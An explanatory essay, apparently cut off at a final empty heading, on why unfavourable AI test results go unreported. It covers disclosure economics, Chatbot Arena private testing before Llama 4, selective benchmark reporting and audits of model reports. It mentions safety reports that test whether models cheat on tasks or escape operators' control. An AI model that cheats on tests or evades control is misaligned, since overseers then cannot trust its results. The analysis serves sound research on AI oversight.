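# Why unfavourable AI test results go unreported, and what bank model validation can teach about it

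## How a bad test result can go unreported

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and where they fail. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes six groups whose decisions are linked through test scores: the companies that build models, the evaluators who design and score tests, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Few of them can inspect a model themselves. A firm choosing between two models therefore relies largely on published scores as a proxy for their abilities. Investors put money into companies whose models score well, and regulators rely on public scores, incident reports and press coverage.

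Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that let anyone compare systems. MMLU, for instance, is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. Because the tasks are fixed, developers can tune their systems towards them, and sometimes the questions end up in the training data. Keeping the questions private helps only partly. When Dave and colleagues simulated this, scores moved closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks and further away on a few.

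A benchmark score shows little about how a system performs under conditions the benchmark does not cover. An out-of-distribution result is a system's performance on inputs or conditions unlike those its developers built and tuned it on, such as snow for a driving system trained in sunshine, or a programming language that barely appeared in a coding assistant's training data. Such results can come from ordinary use after release or from a stress test, which deliberately puts the system under harsh or unfamiliar conditions. (In banking, "stress test" means an estimate of losses in a severe recession.) Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version of a system in one setting should not carry over automatically to another workflow, user population or jurisdiction,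 because performance changes with configuration and context. A system with an excellent benchmark record can therefore still produce an adverse result (one that makes the system, or its developer's claims about it, look worse) when someone tests it in a new setting.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their staff run tests during development and publish some of the results in a model report, often called a "system card" or "model card". Developers also hire outside evaluators. Academics test whatever they can reach through public access, and government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models too. Academics have no stake in sales but usually lack access to the model's internals and logs. Paid evaluators may have that access but may also depend on the client for their next contract, an arrangement known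 in the credit-rating business as "issuer-pays".

The developer's advantage comes from controlling the data, logs and permission to use the model that testing requires. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies, which build the most advanced general-purpose models, therefore largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what is released and how people interpret it. Outside evaluations typically happen because a company opted in or commissioned them. Bank supervisors faced the same difficulty with banks' own risk models. They ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with the incentive, competence and influence to force changes, which has no settled equivalent for AI developers.

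### Where the result disappears

The earliest way to lose a bad result is never to choose the test that would produce it, and this leaves no trace. Kalkar and colleagues find the coverage of AI harms spotty, with most attention on what text models can do and much less on how people use them or what happens to the larger system around them. Such gaps can arise without bad faith, because testing is expensive and there is no end to the conditions one could try. Even a legal duty to test leaves most conditions untried. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for thirty minutes, but not for longer, and they need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A manufacturer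 that never tests for the heavier rider, an out-of-distribution case, has no bad result to report.

If the test does go ahead, the result depends on how much effort goes into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. The same model can score badly with a bare question and well with a good prompt, a code interpreter and an hour to work. When the test measures whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, a low score is the favourable result, and a half-hearted attempt will produce one. When the skill is commercially attractive, developers are tempted instead to put great effort into testing their own model and to use a default set-up for the competitor's. Outside evaluators can also under-elicit without meaning to. Evaluators have reported limited access to model details and what Kalkar and colleagues call "razor-thin"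 turnaround times.

A bad result can also go unreported when a developer repeats a test and publishes only the last run. Repeating a test is often good practice, because language models give different answers from one run to the next and developers need to test again after fixing a fault. But a system with a one-in-five chance of passing on any attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. A developer may also tune a fix so closely to the failed test that the system passes it but fails the next unfamiliar one. Dave and colleagues treat publishing only the favourable result as normal enough to build into their simulation, where a company's published score on a benchmark is always the best measurement so far and can never fall. Companies did something similar on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena when they tested many versions of a model and published the best one's score.

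A result that survives all this can still be left out of the model report. Selective reporting means choosing which tests, or which of the versions tested, to publish based on how they came out. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, because every report has limited room and a developer can truthfully call an omitted test preliminary or unrepresentative. Milder methods include averaging a bad score with scores from several easier tests.

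Finally, a result can be redacted. An outside evaluator's contract may give the company a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's public report. There are good reasons to want this right, since a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help an attacker. But the company decides what to remove and also benefits from the removal. In September 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, and Kalkar and colleagues already see tensions over publication as a threat to that work. If a redaction is marked, readers at least know that something is missing, which they don't with the other losses.

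### Why silence ought to be costly

That merit matters a great deal in economics, where a well-known argument holds that sellers cannot profit from hiding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. Customers can see from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, customers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, sensible customers assume the box is empty, so any seller with apples in the box will want to label it.

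Economists call this unravelling, because those with the best results disclose first and those below them follow. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so a student with 3.5 does better by revealing too. Once everyone above 2.9 has done so, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the next group has reason to reveal. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has anything to gain from silence.

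Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the general case with a salesman who may conceal any of his data but may not misreport them. Because he could always reveal everything, whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as the full data would. But if the buyer understands how he chooses what to report, her estimates must be right on average across all the cases that could arise. Since none of them is too low, none can be too high either, and she reaches the same estimate as she would under full disclosure. If this held for AI, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

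The argument depends on several conditions, one of which is that claims are checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can confirm, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce is like the diamond's weight, but a statement that a model is safe and reliable is closer to the promise of happiness.

Disclosure must also be cheap. If publishing costs the seller an amount c, perhaps because rivals learn from it, sellers with results below some threshold T will stay silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller at the threshold gets T − c by publishing and T/2, the average quality of those below it, by staying silent. These are equal when T = 2c, so a cost of 0.05 keeps the worst tenth of results hidden.

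The condition that most plainly fails for AI is that buyers know what information the seller has. Milgrom acknowledges that in his model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but doesn't explore that case. He does analyse the case where a buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every missing item is no better than the worst one shown. A reader of a model report with twelve benchmarks could reason the same way if she knew how many tests the developer had run.

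### When nobody can tell whether there was a test

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding bad news. Firms with uninformed managers have average prospects, which raises the price investors will pay for shares in any silent firm. A manager with bad news can therefore get a higher share price by staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same effect for product risks, where firms with bad results "ride on the coattails" of firms that never tested.

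A small example shows how much can stay hidden. Suppose an AI system's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, the developer has a test result that reveals the quality exactly. Otherwise it has no result and cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a result can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, given what they see.

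Call the price of a silent developer's system t. A developer with a result above t earns more by publishing, and one with a result below t earns more by keeping quiet. The silent group is thus a mixture. Developers without a result make up a weight of 1 − p and have an average quality of ½. Developers hiding a result make up a weight of pt and have an average quality of t/2. For buyers to be right about the group, the price must equal its average:

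t = [(1 − p)·½ + pt·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pt² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t)

and adding (1 − p)t² to both sides turns this into

t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)²

Taking square roots and solving for t:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

Since quality is spread evenly, t is also the share of held results that stay hidden. It follows from the formula that the share of all developers who are silent is √(1 − p), and the share of silent developers who are hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − p).

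| Chance p that the developer holds a result | Held results that stay hidden | Developers who are silent | Silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

At p = 0.5, systems whose developers hide their test results have an average quality of about 0.21, but buyers pay 0.41 for them. Developers who never tested bear part of the cost, because their systems also sell for 0.41 but are worth 0.5 on average.

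Because of the square root, the hidden share falls slowly as p rises. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 makes untested developers fifty times rarer but cuts the hidden share only from 41% to 9%. To bring it down to 1%, buyers would have to be able to count on a result existing in about 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Encouraging developers to test more is therefore, on its own, a slow way to bring out bad results.

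Revealing which developers have tested works much faster. Once buyers know that a particular developer holds a result, p is 1 for that developer, t falls to zero and the apple-box logic applies again. Once they know that a developer has not tested, they stop suspecting it and pay 0.5 for its system. Only developers with bad results are worse off. In practice, it is hard to prove that a developer has not tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify a firm's ignorance, while a government, with subpoenas and testimony under oath, has some chance of finding out what a firm knows. Requiring developers to register each test before it begins would help, though a developer could still try the test privately first and register only when it expected to pass.

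The value of p also varies between tests. Everybody assumes that a large developer has run the famous benchmarks, so a missing result there looks bad. Hardly anybody outside the company knows whether it tried its medical model on records from a rural clinic, or its agent on a network with unfamiliar software. If buyers put that chance at one in ten, the developer will withhold 49% of the results it has. Under Dye's mechanism, developers can most easily withhold bad results from unusual stress tests, which are the tests most likely to reveal out-of-distribution failures.

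Sellers who design the test have a further advantage. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose what information to generate, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. The example above suggests why. A certificate that quality exceeds t brings the seller the same average price as publishing every exact score above t, so the seller gains nothing from a more informative test. They also find that a planner could improve matters by raising the certification standard.

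The percentages describe a seller who cares only about today's price, and real firms publish more bad news than such a seller would. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot account for how often managers forecast bad news. Concern for reputation and fear of lawsuits may each explain part of the gap. AI developers have both motives, and some promote themselves as candid. The square-root relation is still useful because it shows that a little doubt about whether a test exists is enough to make hiding a bad result profitable.

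### Do people assume the worst?

Even if everyone knew that a developer held a result, unravelling would still need buyers who treat silence as the worst possible news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender holds private information and chooses whether to pass it to a receiver, who then has to act. The researchers recorded the choices and asked both sides what they believed.

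Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders therefore withheld information deliberately, having correctly judged that they would benefit.

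In the worked example, a developer hides every result below the price buyers pay for a system with no reported result. Suppose every developer has tested, so buyers should pay nothing for such a system, but they still pay 0.3. Then developers hide 30% of results, and buyers pay that price for systems worth 0.15 on average.

A laboratory game leaves out a good deal, including journalists and rival companies with an interest in pointing out missing results. Still, the condition about feedback is worrying for AI. A receiver in an experiment can learn over repeated rounds what was being withheld, but an AI company's customer seldom finds out what an unpublished test showed, and by the time she does, a new model may be on sale. A public list of tests would help customers most if someone also marked the tests with no published result.

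### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

The obvious answer to all this is to make disclosure compulsory. The difficulty is that a developer can comply by having nothing to disclose.

If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers who do not suspect that a test took place will value the product at 0.5 when the developer reports nothing. Suppose the developer is considering a test that nobody else will see. If disclosure is optional, it publishes any result above 0.5 and hides the rest. Half the time it publishes a result, worth 0.75 on average, and the other half it stays silent and gets 0.5. The average is 0.625, so the test gains it 0.125 before the cost of testing. If disclosure is compulsory, the developer gets whatever the result shows, which averages 0.5, the same as it would get without testing. The test then gains it nothing on average, so any cost is a reason not to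 run it.

Polinsky and Shavell prove a more general version. In their model, firms can pay to learn the risk of their product, and the value of learning is always higher when disclosure is voluntary. This is because a firm that tests can withhold a bad result, while a firm that doesn't test is suspected of withholding one. The second effect also appears in the numerical example. If buyers have already lowered their valuation of a product with no reported result to 0.41, optional disclosure makes the test worth 0.17 to the developer instead of 0.125.

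In their model, unlike in the example, compulsory disclosure weakens the incentive to test but does not remove it, because a firm that sets its own price can adjust it to what it learns. When the demand curve is a straight line, testing is worth half as much to the firm as it is to society. Developers also test to improve their products, and no disclosure rule removes that motive.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to find out more, and some of the extra findings are good news that buyers can use. They could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

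An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), also has sellers investigating more when they may keep quiet, but it concludes that they then investigate too much and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. The example shows how both can be right. The developer's gain of 0.125 is the buyers' loss, since they pay 0.625 on average for systems worth 0.5. A test that only helps a seller get a better price has no value to society. An out-of-distribution test of an AI system usually does more. A customer may decide not to deploy the system in conditions where it fails, or the developer may repair it, and then society loses something if the test isn't run. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* also shows that, even in Shavell's own setting, compulsory disclosure stops being ideal when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate,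 as AI developers surely do.

Liability can change a firm's incentive to disclose bad results, but it does not always encourage disclosure. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk, so in Polinsky and Shavell's model it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. Under a negligence rule, firms take the care the law requires, escape liability, and face the same incentives as they would without liability. Penalties for concealment can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, makes the seller disclose less often. A plausible explanation is that buyers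 who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's asset, which makes silence more attractive.

The simplest fix is to require the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should make them publish it. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, citing bicycle brakes and mattresses as evidence. To specify a test, a rule-writer must know where the product is likely to fail, and with AI systems the developer has most of that knowledge.

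## Chatbot Arena: many private versions, one published score

If developers favour tests that suit them, one remedy is to let the public write the questions. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that university researchers launched in May 2023, does this. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. New questions arrive every day, so a developer cannot simply train its model on the answers. The site became the best-known public ranking of chatbots, and companies advertised their places on it. The companies did not control the questions, but some tried many versions of a model on the site and published only one score.

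### How votes become a score

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. Each model i has a strength βᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points:

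score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · β

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their matches, excluding ties, and one with a 10-point lead should win about 51%. The method can also compare models that never face each other, using their results against shared opponents.

Scores are uncertain because votes are limited. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The method also assumes the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how the model performs, and private testing undermines that assumption.

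### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines records of about two million matches, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting fewer matches than its proprietary rivals.

The site's public data left out private tests. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 matches between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and began each by asking the models who they were. The site discards votes where a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the rankings. Models with codenames such as "spider" and "goose" answered that Meta had trained them.

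The researchers counted 27 private Meta versions on the main leaderboard before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. Another 16 on the leaderboard for image questions brought the total to 43. Google had ten, Amazon had seven, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of the site's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The three months also included Meta's launch preparations, so the gap between Meta and the others may be unusually wide.

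A developer could see each version's score, withdraw the versions it did not want and release the best. Like the investors in Dye's model, readers of the leaderboard could not tell how much a company was holding back, or whether a new entry was its first attempt or its twenty-seventh.

Private versions also gave developers more data, because a developer that runs its own model receives every question visitors ask it. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of the matches the researchers sampled, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Arena replied that open models account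 for 40.9% of the leaderboard's matches and that an earlier figure of 8.8% had left out open-weight models. The revised paper puts open-weight and fully open-source models together at 38.6%, so little of that disagreement remains.

To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with none, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the site. They compared each with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, using another AI model as the judge. As the share of site data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. The scores on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The site's data therefore improved performance on questions like the site's but not on MMLU. Arena objects that a fixed test with an AI judge differs from its live site. This is a good reason to doubt the exact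 size of the gain, but a developer could still learn a lot from the site's questions, since about 7% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

Models could also largely disappear from the site without notice. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they changed the mix of questions and dropped one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed, because the dropped model's old results still counted towards everyone's score.

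### What choosing the best of N does

Suppose a developer submits N equally good versions, and each score is the true value plus normally distributed noise. The highest score is below x only if all N scores are, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single score is below x. The mean of that distribution is the expected top score, which is about 1.5 standard errors above the true value for N = 10 and about 2.0 for N = 27.

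| Versions tried | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, at 1,000 votes each | In points, at 3,000 votes each | How often a "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 | 28% |

Private testing breaks the rating model's assumption because the developer chooses which version to publish based on its score. The votes for each version may be a fair sample, but the software treats the published score as if the developer had submitted only one model and accepted whatever score it got. This also makes the margin of error misleading, as the last column shows. With 27 versions, an interval that should contain the true score 95% of the time does so only half the time.

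Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects true differences. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, which adds a sampling error of 6.3 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of 27 versions will score about 42 points above the average. True differences account for 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of the variance and the same share of the winner's lead. The developer has gained about 38 points by finding a version that visitors like better and about 4 points by luck.

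Most of the argument between the researchers and the site's operators is about these two kinds of gain. In their simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. They also showed that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one when only the weaker family's developer could test several versions. An earlier version of the simulation put the gain at about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that this number depended entirely on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions would vary, and that it mixed luck with real differences between models. They also wrote that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model.

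The two sides give similar estimates of the gain from luck alone. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The approximate formula that Singh and colleagues use gives 17.7, and the exact calculation gives 14. All three are much smaller than 100, though 11 points can still move a model up several places where the leaderboard is crowded.

The researchers also tried it on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can withdraw the lower score still benefits from the noise, and with two copies and about 1,000 votes each,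 the average benefit would be 6 points. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, and a gap of that size is harder to explain by chance.

### The model on the leaderboard and the model on offer

The operators' defence of choosing the best version works only if the developer then releases that version, which Meta did not do with Llama 4. When it launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for a model called Maverick. It had earned that place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the Maverick that people could download was a different model. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site later tested it.

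Within days, the operators announced that they were changing their rules so that "this confusion doesn't occur in the future" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later that year, the abstract no longer named Meta. It described "one provider" that had tested 27 private versions before making one public, which ranked second.

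The main problem here, more than luck or private testing, was that the experimental Maverick's score gave customers no information about the model they could use. Visitors to the site may really have preferred the experimental version. The released model's bad result came out only because Meta had made that model public, which allowed the site to test it too.

### What the site changed

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere had tested no private versions before the researchers began their experiment, which weakens that comparison. Even without favouritism, a rule open to everyone can have very unequal results, because large companies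 make more versions and are more likely to know that they can test them.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena for five changes, two of them to private testing. They wanted it to publish the score of every version permanently and to limit how many versions a provider could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena adopted neither. It promised instead to state openly that providers may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also mark the score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The other three requests were to choose more fairly which models appear in matches, to treat open and proprietary models equally when retiring them, and to list every model the site has removed. Arena's reply addressed only the last of these, promising to mark retired models explicitly.

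New votes help because they weren't used to select the model. But if the site pools 2,000 new votes with 3,000 earlier ones, the boost that luck gives the best of 27 versions falls only from about 13 points to about 8. Discarding the earlier votes would remove that boost at once. The operators have occasionally done this. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 they recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month, without giving a reason.

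The rules in force in late October 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

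Developers may still test several unreleased versions of a model under codenames, receive the results privately from the site, and withdraw any version. The leaderboard does not show how many versions a company tried. It now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, but Arena calculates this range only from the scores' margins of error, without adjusting for versions the developer tested and dropped.

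Arena has meanwhile become a large business. Reuters reported in January 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reports that by October it had raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, and that its annualised revenue had grown from $30 million to over $100 million. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that this revenue comes from paid evaluations. The investors named in the funding reports are mostly venture-capital firms and include none of the leading AI developers, although TechCrunch (2026) described the companies on the leaderboard as Arena's backers. Pressure on Arena is therefore more likely to come from its customers than from its investors. To the extent that model developers buy the evaluations, Arena has the issuer-pays problem, and a rule forcing those customers to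 publish their worst scores would be expensive for Arena to introduce.

### Accurate scores can still be selected

None of this means that developers make up their results. Epoch AI, a research group, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

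| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but for any single model the check would miss an exaggeration of less than about four to six points. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of those are higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of roughly 1.0, so the developers may have exaggerated slightly, but probably by no more than about three points.

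When Meta launched Maverick, it published a GPQA score within the margin of error of Epoch AI's, but it also advertised a leaderboard place that belonged to another version of the model. Both findings would be consistent with developers seldom inventing scores but selecting which ones to publish. Inventing a GPQA score is risky because the questions are public and anyone with access to the model can rerun them. Withdrawing a low score from a private test carries hardly any risk because outsiders have nothing to rerun. However, eight scores on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule about honesty, and GPQA is an easy case because outsiders can check the scores.

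On tests where the set-up matters more, an outsider's result can differ widely from the developer's even if neither made up a number. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, describes a case on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI's published score for its model o1 was much higher than the one Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the test. Reiter attributes the gap to changes OpenAI made to the test procedure, which he thinks it could perhaps justify but which made comparison with other systems meaningless.

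Rerunning one benchmark also can't reveal which others a developer left out. A model might be exactly level with its rival on average across many benchmarks, ahead on some and behind on others, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the gap between them. If its developer publishes only the better half of the results, the model will appear to lead by 4 points on average, and anyone who reruns the published tests will find every score correct.

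Mistral, the French developer, had not published a GPQA score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI's table used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The gap was easy to notice because the other seven developers had all reported GPQA scores.

There is little evidence on how developers choose benchmarks for launch announcements. Reiter's impression is that announcements often ignore the better-designed ones because it is easier to make amazing claims with dubious ones, but he gives no count. A useful count would compare the benchmarks in each announcement with those the developer reported for its previous model, and with results that outsiders later obtained for the new one. Dropping a benchmark just as the developer's scores on it fall behind would suggest selection, while dropping one because every new model gets nearly full marks would not.

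## What developers' own model reports include and leave out

Researchers have measured the gaps in model reports more carefully than those in launch announcements. A model report is often the only public evidence that a developer ran a particular test. Audits published in 2025 found that developers report a model's capabilities more often than its risks, and seldom describe a test well enough for others to repeat it. When a result is missing, an audit of published documents can't show whether the developer didn't run the test or withheld a bad result. Finding out requires an account from inside the company, and a few such accounts exist.

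### The developer as editor

These reports have become long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It describes the model's safeguards and assesses whether the model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, break into computer networks or manipulate others. It also covers loss of control (the risk that a model acts in ways its operators cannot stop) and whether the model cheats on tasks. The cybersecurity chapter, which is typical, sets out how harm could occur, whether the model has reached a skill level Google considers critical, how the testers elicited that skill, what outside testers did, and what Google concludes.

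New laws require some disclosures, but developers still choose most of the tests, the wording, the publication date and which releases get a report. OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches", so a smaller update may get only release notes. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so models it keeps for its own use don't get one. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a Risk Report, which it expects to issue every three to six months. In the August 2026 edition, it disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release.

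Developers also cut text from their reports to keep some information secret. In a pilot version of its Risk Report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. An internal review team and METR, an independent evaluator, saw the full text and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. This gave readers some assurance about the cuts, but Anthropic still decided how much public benefit was enough.

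### Skills more often than risks

The broadest audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers companies' disclosures in general, including their model reports. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, several of which concern testing. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could contest the results before publication.

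| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Enough detail to repeat a risk test | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

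Wan and colleagues give a commercial explanation for the difference between capability tests and risk tests. Good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help customers who later sue.

The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of declining openness than it seems. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, changed 36 and kept only nine, making several stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and those that do tend to score higher. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no later edition, but Stanford HAI's more recent *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers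 rarely report frontier models' results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers wrote at release with what appeared later. They collected 186 release reports and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, and looked for seven subjects:

- bias
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups of people
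- environmental cost
- privacy
- financial cost
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A source scored 0 on a subject if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

This comparison makes developers look worse than they are. The researchers found outside papers by searching for the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so those papers were likely to score well. A release report has to cover everything about a model and can score 0 on any subject it skips. Still, the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. Unequal performance is the subject closest to an out-of-distribution result, because systems often do worst for groups that rarely appear in the training data.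 Google's reports averaged 1.33 on that subject, OpenAI's 1.18, Meta's 0.75 and Anthropic's 0.67, all close to the score for a vague mention.

Some companies report less than they used to. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact dropped across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Companies that used to publish such figures evidently knew how to produce them, so inability probably doesn't explain the decline.

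### Published results with missing details

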